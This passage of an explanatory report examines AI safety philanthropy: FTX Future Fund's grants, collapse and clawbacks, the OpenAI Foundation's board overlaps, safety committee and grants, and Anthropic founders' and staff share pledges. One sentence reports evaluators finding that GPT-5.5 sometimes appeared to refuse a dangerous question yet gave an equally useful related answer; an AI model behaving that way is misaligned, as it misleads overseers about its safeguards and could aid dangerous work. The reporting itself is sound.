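The same reader conceded that secrecy also has drawbacks. Regrantors can favour friends without outsiders noticing, and people who know that some regrantors live in the San Francisco Bay Area have a reason to socialise there. The reader suggested that regrantors publish anonymous descriptions of the projects they wanted, with a form for applicants. Strangers could then apply without knowing whom to flatter, but regrantors would lose one attraction of the programme, which was not having to read applications.

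### Did the fund waste money?

FTX's new managers later sued its former executives and called the foundation's grants "frequently misguided and sometimes dystopian", according to Fortune (2023). Their examples included $400,000 for animated videos about effective altruism and a grant for a book on how to work out what humans value. Fortune puts the book grant at $30,000, but Molly White, in a newsletter quoting a report on FTX's payments, gives $300,000. The lawyers who chose these examples were trying to show that the foundation mainly served to improve its founders' image. A few odd grants among hundreds are weak evidence about the rest, and some grants are likely to look foolish when a fund deliberately tries unusual projects.

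The spending that staff directed themselves is a more serious concern, because it made up more than half the total and may have done the least to fill funding gaps. Staff had expected other funders to support the best projects in this group anyway, and wrote in June that experience had generally matched their expectations. Of this spending, $31 million went to three organisations close to effective altruism: Longview Philanthropy ($15 million), the Centre for Effective Altruism (about $14 million) and Lightcone Infrastructure ($2 million).

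Some expensive projects did depend on FTX, however. Lightcone's conference centre in Berkeley is still operating, but Oliver Habryka thinks nobody would have risked paying for it without FTX's money. He would make the same choice again, knowing how it turned out.

The fund's own staff judged regranting favourably within four months of the launch. They said it was too early to tell whether they had avoided waste, and planned a systematic review for October.

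A reader proposed a better test, in which the fund would compare applicants who only just received money with those who only just missed it, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. A difference in their achievements years later would suggest what effect the grants had. Because the fund chose regrantors partly at random, it could also compare the grants made by cautious and adventurous people. Anyone with the old applications could still try the first test, but would need to trace the unsuccessful applicants as well.

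### Who checked the donor?

Bankman-Fried was already part of the effective altruism movement, and he chose others from it to run the fund. It was therefore unsurprising, but not reassuring, that effective altruism became the largest category of spending. One of the largest grants went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded. The fund did not say in its progress report whether he took part in that decision.

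FTX also had a financial stake in AI. In 2021 it invested $500 million in Anthropic, 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI projects by June 2022. Grantees might have had reason to be careful about criticising AI companies, whether or not anyone at FTX would have minded.

The foundation was not clearly separate from the company and the family behind it. In a lawsuit, FTX alleged that Bankman-Fried's father, Joseph Bankman, had directed gifts to Stanford University, where he taught law. Alameda Research, FTX's sister company, allegedly sold about $4 million of Bitcoin to pay for one of them. Fortune (2023) reported that lawyers for Bankman-Fried's parents denied the claims.

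One of the few warnings came from routine university paperwork. In comments on the fund's launch announcement, the University of California, Irvine, wrote that it could not confirm, as state tax law and university policy required, that the FTX Foundation was a 501(c)(3). UC Berkeley asked about the foundation's charitable status in the Bahamas. UC Santa Cruz asked for the basic details it needed to register a sponsor, and other users downvoted the question.

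In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, describes another missed warning. FTX wrongly told her that her grant was not taxable, and she put this down to the usual messiness of effective altruism.

None of this proved that FTX was stealing from its customers. Grantees could not have audited an exchange, and many investors with far more resources also missed the fraud. But a large grantee could have asked which company would send the payment, whether the foundation was a registered charity, and whether it already held enough money to pay the grants it had promised. If the donor had refused to answer, a charity might have delayed hiring, even if it kept the grant. The fund never disclosed the size of its endowment. FTX's lawyers later alleged that the foundation's money came directly from bank accounts containing customers' deposits.

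Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, tightened its checks on donors after FTX collapsed, according to a summary of Robinson's *EV updates* (2023). The law firm Mintz investigated and found no evidence that the charity's leaders had known about the fraud.

### When the payments stopped

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. In their resignation letter, they apologised and offered to answer questions in their own time. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried, who had taken billions of dollars from customers, is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

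The fund said it had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, but this did not protect people still waiting for approved grants. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate at Cambridge in October, relying on a $158,000 grant to cover fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived when FTX collapsed. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reports that his college gave him until 31 January to find another source of funding. He could not find one and left the next day.

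Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. Someone Elizabeth knew had quit a job and moved to another country, believing FTX's money would continue, and then had to pay to move back. Elizabeth thinks this would have been unwise even if FTX had been honest. Still, the fund aimed to persuade people to change careers quickly, and those who trusted it most risked the largest losses.

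The damage spread beyond FTX's grantees. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for similar grants and invited people whom FTX had left without funding to apply, so groups that had never received anything from FTX faced more competition for less money. Lightcone had already committed to renovating its conference centre, and had run out of money by early 2023.

### How creditors recover a donation

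A clawback is a legal demand that a recipient return money. Under US bankruptcy law, payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy are the easiest to recover, but creditors can also challenge fraudulent transfers from the previous two years. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

A charity may have to repay a grant even if it has already spent the money as promised. Suppose a donor steals $1 million from customers and gives it to a research group, which spends it on salaries. The customers got nothing in return for their money, so the law can put their claim before the group's. The group would then have to find another $1 million, perhaps by dismissing researchers who had nothing to do with the theft.

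FTX's managers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and tried to recover the largest first. By May 2024, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to an independent examiner's report quoted in Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*. They decided that the smallest gifts were not worth the legal costs of recovery.

Effective Ventures repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation. This was more than the Future Fund had given to AI projects by June 2022. The settlement money came from outside Effective Ventures' projects, and Habryka guessed in *Habryka's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had paid. If so, donations that could have supported new work went to FTX's creditors instead. The University of Toronto also prepared to return a grant of nearly $500,000, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return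 FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, announced that it had returned all its FTX money.

Lightcone Infrastructure fought for longer. FTX wanted back about $4 million in grants, nearly all of which Lightcone had spent or committed, and a $1 million deposit that FTX had put up for a property purchase. FTX rejected Lightcone's settlement offer of roughly $700,000 to $900,000 and sued in May 2024. Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined, according to Habryka.

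Lightcone eventually returned about half of what it had received from FTX and spent another 15% on lawyers, according to a statement by Habryka quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the case. He had left some of FTX's letters unanswered because every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait, and he later thought this advice was mostly a mistake.

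*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024, although existing disputes could continue. Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reports that in January 2026, FTX's trust was still appealing a ruling that let a former employee direct $650,000 of bonus pay to a nonprofit.

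### Who should bear the loss?

Elizabeth had about a fifth of her $33,000 grant left when FTX collapsed, and spent months trying to return the remainder. The estate did not answer, so she decided to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity. She argues that keeping it would help make theft for a good cause acceptable. She thinks grantees need not give up money they have already earned by working or spent on costs such as taxes and moving house, but should give up the rest unless this would cause real hardship.

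A reader thought that charities should have less protection from having to repay than individuals, because a researcher who works for a year has given up a year's income elsewhere, while a cancer charity that spends stolen money on cancer research has achieved its purpose. This assumes that repaying would leave the charity little worse off, which is true only if it can find the money without cutting other work.

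Habryka considers the law too harsh on nonprofits. A 1998 law protects some gifts from individuals who later go bankrupt, and he would extend similar protection to gifts from companies and foundations. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that the 1998 law does not apply if the donor meant to defraud creditors, so extending it would not have helped Lightcone. Broader protection could also encourage the owners of a failing company to give everything it had to their favourite causes before creditors could claim it. The participant suggested that protection for large gifts might depend on whether the company had a proper audit, which would give charities a reason to ask for one.

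FTX's managers sold about two-thirds of the company's Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to a New York Times article in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). The sale helped pay customers the full value of their accounts, which was more than they had first expected. But that value was fixed at the date of the bankruptcy, so customers missed the later rise in Bitcoin.

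### What an honest crash would have done

Most of the harm from the missing payments did not depend on fraud. Suppose an honest donor with $1 billion in one cryptocurrency promises 50 groups $1 million a year each for five years. The promises total $250 million, a quarter of the donor's wealth. If the price falls by 90% after the first payments, the donor has perhaps $100 million left to cover the remaining $200 million. By then, people will have left jobs and signed leases, and other funders will face a surge of applications, as they did after FTX's collapse. Donors whose wealth is mainly Anthropic shares could leave grantees in a similar position.

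The fund's rapid growth made the effects of its collapse worse. If it had grown over five years, fewer people would have been starting new jobs or degrees when it disappeared, and other funders would have had time to get to know its grantees.

Clawbacks are different, because creditors have no reason to pursue the old gifts of an honest donor who becomes poorer but can still pay its debts. Even without fraud, creditors can sometimes recover gifts that a company made when it was already insolvent. But fraud makes more of the donations recoverable and leaves charities with fewer defences. It also created the moral problem that Elizabeth faced, which would not have arisen if the money had just lost its value.

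A donor can prevent many broken promises by selling enough of the asset and moving the cash to an independent charity or a donor-advised fund before anyone relies on it. The Future of Life Institute already owned Buterin's gift when its investments fell in 2022, so it could decide for itself what to cut. Holding the cash in a separate account would not have protected FTX's grantees from clawbacks, because the money had belonged to someone else.

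## The OpenAI Foundation as a funder of AI safety

Like the FTX Future Fund, the OpenAI Foundation gets its money from one company, but it also controls that company. It is a nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Some of its grants fund work on the dangers of AI. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

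### How a charity came to own a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' profits. The nonprofit stayed in charge but did much less itself, and its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring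 in October 2025.

The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth $130 billion, and rights to further shares. It controls the company through a separate class of shares, which gives it alone the power to appoint directors. It could therefore sell some of its other shares to pay for grants without losing control.

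### The same people on two boards

Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists eight foundation directors as of June 2026, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. All but Zico Kolter also had a vote on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. David Vélez and Robin Vince have since joined both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

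The attorneys general attached conditions meant to keep profit out of safety decisions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' profits. Kolter's committee can demand changes to a model or block its release. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), people who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, though the company's own compliance chief helps provide it.

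Both states also wanted the foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board. In September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined Kolter's committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

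Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he soon returned, and only one director from that time remains. More recently, Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally asked the company to delay two models and that its questions had held up others. This is better evidence of real control, although nobody has published the reasons for the delays. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had any staff to oversee the company, although the foundation had hired several people to make grants.

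The published conditions cover those grants in much less detail, with no minimum for the foundation's giving and no rule about who should choose the recipients.

### What it has given

The foundation gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024. Two of them were clearly for AI safety, according to the Observer: $1 million for a fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley. Together they made up about a quarter of the total.

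In 2025 the foundation, the country's richest charity, gave about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to 208 community nonprofits. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) describes many of them as churches, food banks and after-school programmes with little connection to AI. That left roughly half a million dollars for everything else, so the foundation gave almost nothing to AI safety that year.

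On 24 March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, promised at least $1 billion "over the next year". Some press reports took this to mean the calendar year, but the promise runs until March 2027. The foundation seems to have kept it early. It had approved $1 billion by the start of December and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The main commitments it has announced are as follows, in millions of dollars:

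| Purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 250 | initial commitment, spring 2026 |
| AI resilience | more than 130 | nearly final in June |
| Public data for health research | more than 125 | announced in September |
| Alzheimer's disease | 100 | announced in April |
| Community nonprofits | 59.5 | announced in June and October |
| **Total** | **about 665** | |

Only the "AI resilience" programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, includes work on AI safety. His *Resilience in the age of AI* defines AI resilience as everything society needs to limit AI's risks and enjoy its benefits. The programme has four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

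How much of this counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Pandemic defences would be useful even if AI did not exist, but they also protect against people who use AI to design a virus. The narrowest definition includes only model safety. The foundation has not published how the money is divided among the four areas, but equal shares would give model safety about $32 million. That would make the foundation a medium-sized funder, somewhat smaller than the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

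The foundation has also pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, without setting a deadline. At $1 billion a year, fulfilling the pledge would take 25 years, even if all the money went to those two purposes. The foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, so it is exempt from the US rule that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Under that rule, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year, over four times what all funders together are likely to give to AI safety in 2026.

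Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). That was fair in January but is less so now. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in shares that are not yet publicly listed, so it cannot easily turn $8 billion into cash. Even with the cash, it would need people able to spend it well.

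### The resilience grants and the people who choose them

The foundation had still not named any recipients by November, but one of them, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, announced its own grant. It received $17.2 million to expand a system that reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The system's operators do not have to specify in advance which germ to look for, so it could detect an engineered virus that nobody has seen before.

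SecureBio first spoke to Yonadav Shavit in May 2025, when he worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit introduced the group to Zaremba, and both men later moved to the foundation. In April 2026, after months of checks, SecureBio was still waiting for an answer. The care the foundation took over the grant is reassuring, but a group without a contact at OpenAI would have found it harder to start the conversation.

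A small staff probably cannot take as much care over $1 billion. In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations to build the systems for making grants on this scale. By then it had announced several of its largest commitments. It had been looking for an executive director since March and had not appointed one by September. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had one investigator for every $47 million it gave in 2025. At that ratio, $1 billion a year would need 21 investigators.

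The comparison is rough, because one large grant can take less work than ten small ones, and a long-established university needs fewer checks than a new group. The foundation can also borrow staff from OpenAI, since the California agreement obliges the company to provide reasonable help for free. Few people know more about AI models than these staff, but an OpenAI engineer assessing a proposal to look for flaws in the company's models would be judging work that could embarrass colleagues.

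Hiring experienced grantmakers from other funders avoids this problem but can spread the same opinions across the field. Jacob Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, but he runs the foundation's health programme, so his hiring has little bearing on its AI safety grants. Michael Belinsky's is more relevant because he led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences. But Zaremba and Shavit both came from OpenAI, so the resilience programme is more likely to have OpenAI's blind spots than Coefficient's. This may help researchers whom Coefficient has turned down, but those who study OpenAI's own conduct have more reason to worry.

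### Whether the grants suit the company

The foundation has a conflict of interest even if none of its directors wants to get rich. Suppose it spends $10 million on research that leads to a new safety rule, and the rule lowers OpenAI's value by 0.1%. The foundation's stake would lose about $167 million, more than the resilience programme was about to give away in June. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, but even a director who cares only about curing Alzheimer's disease would have a reason to avoid that grant, because the foundation would have less money to spend on a cure.

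Taylor presents the same connection as a strength, because the foundation will have more to give away if OpenAI succeeds. Catherine Bracy, who leads the nonprofit TechEquity, told Vox that the two organisations would never make a decision that was bad for the company. Her prediction is too strong if Kolter's account of the delayed models is right, since delays cost money. But those were safety decisions, in which the law forbids the company's directors to consider profit, and no similar rule covers the choice of grants.

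Some of the areas the foundation funds suit OpenAI's interests. Its nonprofit programme helps organisations adopt AI tools, which could bring the company customers. The foundation tries to prevent this in its community grants, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) promises recipients that they may use any company's tools or none. The resilience programme may be harder to separate from the company. OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* advertises a job arranging access to OpenAI's models and computing power. Researchers need both, but a group that builds its methods around free OpenAI models would have reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

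More importantly, none of the programme's four areas is about laws that would restrict AI companies or slow them down. Vox reports that OpenAI has fought state laws on AI. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought good outcomes depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see it as one part of a larger task. This view is reasonable because a well-behaved model from one company does not protect anyone from a rival's model, but it also moves attention from what AI companies build to how everyone else can prepare for it.

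Other parts of the plan could hurt OpenAI. Zaremba wants independent institutions to test AI models, and research on young people could produce evidence for the lawsuits that blame chatbots for mental health crises. A published grant to a group whose findings damaged OpenAI would be good evidence of the foundation's independence, and a later renewal would be stronger evidence.

The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio is a partial test of whether its funding affects criticism of OpenAI, because another division of SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models. SecureBio says that the grant will not influence those evaluations and that the foundation agrees. While the grant was pending, the evaluators published serious criticism of GPT-5.5. They found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a closely related answer that was just as useful. Nobody knows whether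 they would be as frank when the grant comes up for renewal.

Even a valuable grant can do harm if the company uses it to deflect criticism. OpenAI could point to the early warning system when critics ask why its models can help with dangerous biology. The system covers only some kinds of attack, and it would flag those sooner but not stop them. The foundation can also block the release of a model, which may sometimes do more for safety than any grant.

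### Critics as applicants

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, formed to oppose the company's exit from nonprofit control. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The coalition wants the foundation to swap some of its OpenAI shares for other assets, so that a fall in the value of AI companies would not wipe out money meant for the public. Selling shares would also weaken the conflict of interest. Grants at the present rate are fairly safe either way, because a 90% fall would still leave nearly $17 billion.

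Some nonprofit leaders want a fuller separation. In the 1990s, California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after they had placed their charitable assets in new foundations with separate boards. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls a drug company, as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, but critics of OpenAI point out that the Danish foundation has an independent board and gives large, predictable sums every year.

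OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters asked what would protect the foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). The foundation has since described itself as a separate corporation that operates independently. This is true in law, but it does not explain how the nine people who sit on both the foundation's board and the company's can make decisions for one independently of the other.

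During its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the coalition, for internal messages about their organising and funding, looking for ties to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission on philanthropy, called this "distressing". A small nonprofit that hopes for a grant might reasonably decide not to criticise OpenAI.

The community grants are evidence against this fear. Several of the first recipients belong to Eyes on OpenAI. One of them, PICO California, received $450,000 after a fairly light application and plans to keep pressing the foundation to do more. Its grant places no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every 501(c)(3). Excluding critics would have looked worse than funding them, even if the grants can be seen as an attempt to buy goodwill. But the grants went to community groups, so they are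 weak evidence of how the foundation would treat an AI safety group that campaigned against OpenAI's next model.

### Paying without choosing

OpenAI the company, rather than the foundation, has also supported safety research through an outside fund. On 19 February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created. The institute selects the projects, and Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's grant. The money brought the fund to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

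OpenAI stated that its money would not influence the selection and would pay for more of the projects that had passed the institute's checks. If the institute keeps to this, OpenAI cannot reject a researcher who has criticised it or reward one who shares its views, and applicants gain nothing by flattering OpenAI's staff. The arrangement also helps with the shortage of grantmakers, since the company did not have to build its own selection team.

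OpenAI still chose which fund to support. The Alignment Project pays for alignment research in fields from economics to cryptography, so the gift does not help groups that want to investigate the company or lobby for a law. The gift also gives the institute's views more weight, because a researcher it rejects cannot apply separately for OpenAI's share of the money.

The design also cannot stop OpenAI, which supplies about a fifth of the money, from declining to give again. Suppose a project might embarrass OpenAI, and the institute thinks funding it would raise the chance of losing the next $7.5 million by ten percentage points. The expected loss would be $750,000, as much as a fairly large project costs. Officials might then prefer a proposal less likely to embarrass OpenAI, even if the company had said nothing.

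Promising five years of funding in advance would postpone this problem, and an endowment would remove it. If the OpenAI Foundation gave an independent research fund $600 million, about 0.4% of the foundation's wealth, and the money earned 5% a year, the fund could spend $30 million annually without asking for more. It could then pay for research that damaged OpenAI. But as with Vitalik Buterin's gift, the donor could not stop the money if the fund began to make bad grants.

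## Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff after the 2026 stock listing

Anthropic's stock listing has given its seven founders and thousands of employees access to more money than the OpenAI Foundation holds under its single board, and each of them can choose which causes to fund. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that raised a record $81.3 billion. At that price, the shares that the founders, staff and company had promised to good causes were worth about $250 billion. All funders together will probably give less than 1% of that amount to AI safety in 2026.

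### Whose shares, and who decides

The founders have promised the most. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding, taken from the amended prospectus, as between 241 million and 245 million shares. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth about $113 billion at the offer price, close to the $112 billion usually reported. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge at $79 billion in October, using the price private investors had last paid.

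The founders can still withdraw their pledges. As *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out, the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much, or to whom.

Anthropic's founders could give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing and keep their say in shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company the founders formed, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder stays in that company by keeping 2% of the shares he or she held at the listing. This removes one reason founders often delay donating shares, which is that doing so reduces their votes. It also means that the founders can fund safety research while they run a company that the researchers may criticise.

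About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that a long-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. According to Canelakes's summary of a TechCrunch analysis, the staff pledges were worth about $23 billion and the match about $53 billion, at $95 a share. For the match to be that large, long-serving employees must have made about two-thirds of the pledges by value. In matching schemes, the employer's contribution normally goes to the charity the employee picked. If Anthropic's scheme works the same way, staff will direct more than three times the amount they pledged themselves, including the match.

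Canelakes considers the staff money closer to moving than the founders'. An employee cannot take shares back once they are in a donor-advised fund.

Anthropic wholly owns the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, so it will keep control of the shares it has moved there. The fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company as of June 2026. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, which would put the next addition at a share price of $124.50. Anthropic has promised more details on how it will govern the fund but has not announced a timetable for spending.

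The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that a nonprofit foundation would have to pay out part of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told the newspaper that under Anthropic's arrangement the company keeps control of the decisions and "transparency is voluntary". An independent trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, four out of seven under the plan described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company, which gives the fund some protection from being used purely for profit, but nobody outside Anthropic can make the fund pay out.

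The arrangements compare as follows, in billions of dollars at the offer price:

| Source of the shares | Value | Who chooses the recipients | How firm the promise is | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 112 | each founder | revocable | some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Staff pledges and company match | 66 | probably each employee | final once a charity or donor-advised fund owns the shares | mostly from spring 2027 |
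| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | Anthropic | shares transferred, but to a company Anthropic owns | no date announced |
| **Total** | **about 250** | | | |

The dates of donations depend on lock-ups, which stop existing shareholders from selling straight after a listing. Most holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to 365, though the timing of the company's quarterly results could free the shares somewhat earlier.

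### How little the totals reveal about AI safety

TechCrunch valued the staff pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund at $156 billion, excluding the founders' pledges, but that value held for only a few hours. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, when the same shares were worth $144 billion. It fell below the offer price the next day, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS. With the founders included, the pledges cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion, which is more than all funders together are likely to give to AI safety in 2026.

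Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders' shares, the fund and TechCrunch's estimate for the staff add up to only about 18%. If 20% is exact, the staff pledges and match are about 50% larger than TechCrunch estimated, but it is more likely that the company rounded up.

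The bigger uncertainty is what the money will pay for. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits and pay groups of people affected by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the newly rich should address AI's economic consequences, and that he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare also expect a share. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to go to global health.

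The company's recent gifts have also gone mostly to causes other than safety research. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to placing young people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. A further $40 million went to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only this last gift, about 9% of the $440 million total, has much to do with AI safety, and it pays for advocacy. Staff may well give differently, since many joined Anthropic out of concern about AI's dangers.

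The next table shows what AI safety would receive if staff gave it 5%, 10% or 30% of their pledges and the match, spread evenly over ten years. The last column compares the amounts at $95 a share with the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from all AI safety funders in 2026.

| Share going to AI safety | Per year at $95 a share | Per year at $83 a share | Compared with all funding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
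| 5% | $380 million | $332 million | 21% |
| 10% | $760 million | $664 million | 41% |
| 30% | $2.28 billion | $1.99 billion | 123% |

Even at 5%, Anthropic's staff would become the field's second-largest source of money, after Coefficient Giving. At 30%, they would more than double the field's funding, and the grants would need about 49 investigators if each had the same workload as Coefficient's did in 2025. But the even spread over ten years is as much a guess as the percentages. Staff who expect AI to transform the world soon might spend everything within three years, in which case 10% would bring in $2.5 billion a year until the donations ended.

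### The wider estimates

In a widely read blog post in May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies, not just Anthropic, could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Alexander Berger gave a similar figure of about $40 billion, which he compared to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations, according to Stan.

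Ransohoff's figure depends on the companies keeping their value and on people giving as much as they intend to. At $95 a share, all of Anthropic's promised shares were worth about $285 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The owners would have to spend about 8% of this combined value each year to give $37 billion annually from these holdings alone, well above the 5% minimum for private foundations. Donations from other AI fortunes would make the estimate easier to reach.

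History gives reasons for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI's dangers and promise could give this generation more urgency. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so another $37 billion would raise that total by about 6%, but even a few per cent of the increase would be an enormous sum for AI safety.

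### Reactions to the company's plans

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the rival developer xAI, objected to the Public Benefit Fund and wrote on X that Anthropic should give the shares "directly to the public". Although he has an interest in criticising a competitor, it is still fair to ask why a company's own board should choose who benefits if its success affects everyone. Divided equally among about 340 million Americans, the fund's shares would have been worth roughly $220 each on 23 November. Nobody would then have to decide how to use the fund, but it would have no money left for research that few individuals would pay for themselves.

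Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on television that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Such a gift could earn the company goodwill in Washington, whatever the founder's motive. The company's public benefit fund may not use its shares to pay for lobbying or political contributions, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. But this rule does not limit the company's other spending, such as its gift to Public First Action, or what founders and staff do with their own money.

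Investors complain instead that issuing new shares for charity leaves every other shareholder with a smaller part of the business. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, drew attention to the accounting charge for these gifts in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors. Anyone who bought at the listing could read about the plans beforehand, which weakens the complaint, but future additions to the fund could still become unpopular if profits disappoint.

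### Why the money may follow familiar advisers

If TechCrunch's estimate is right, the roughly 2,650 employees in the donation programme will direct an average of nearly $29 million each, including the match. Early employees will probably direct far more and recent ones far less. Most of these employees have demanding jobs. Few want to assess charities themselves, and many would prefer to leave the details to a fund manager they trust.

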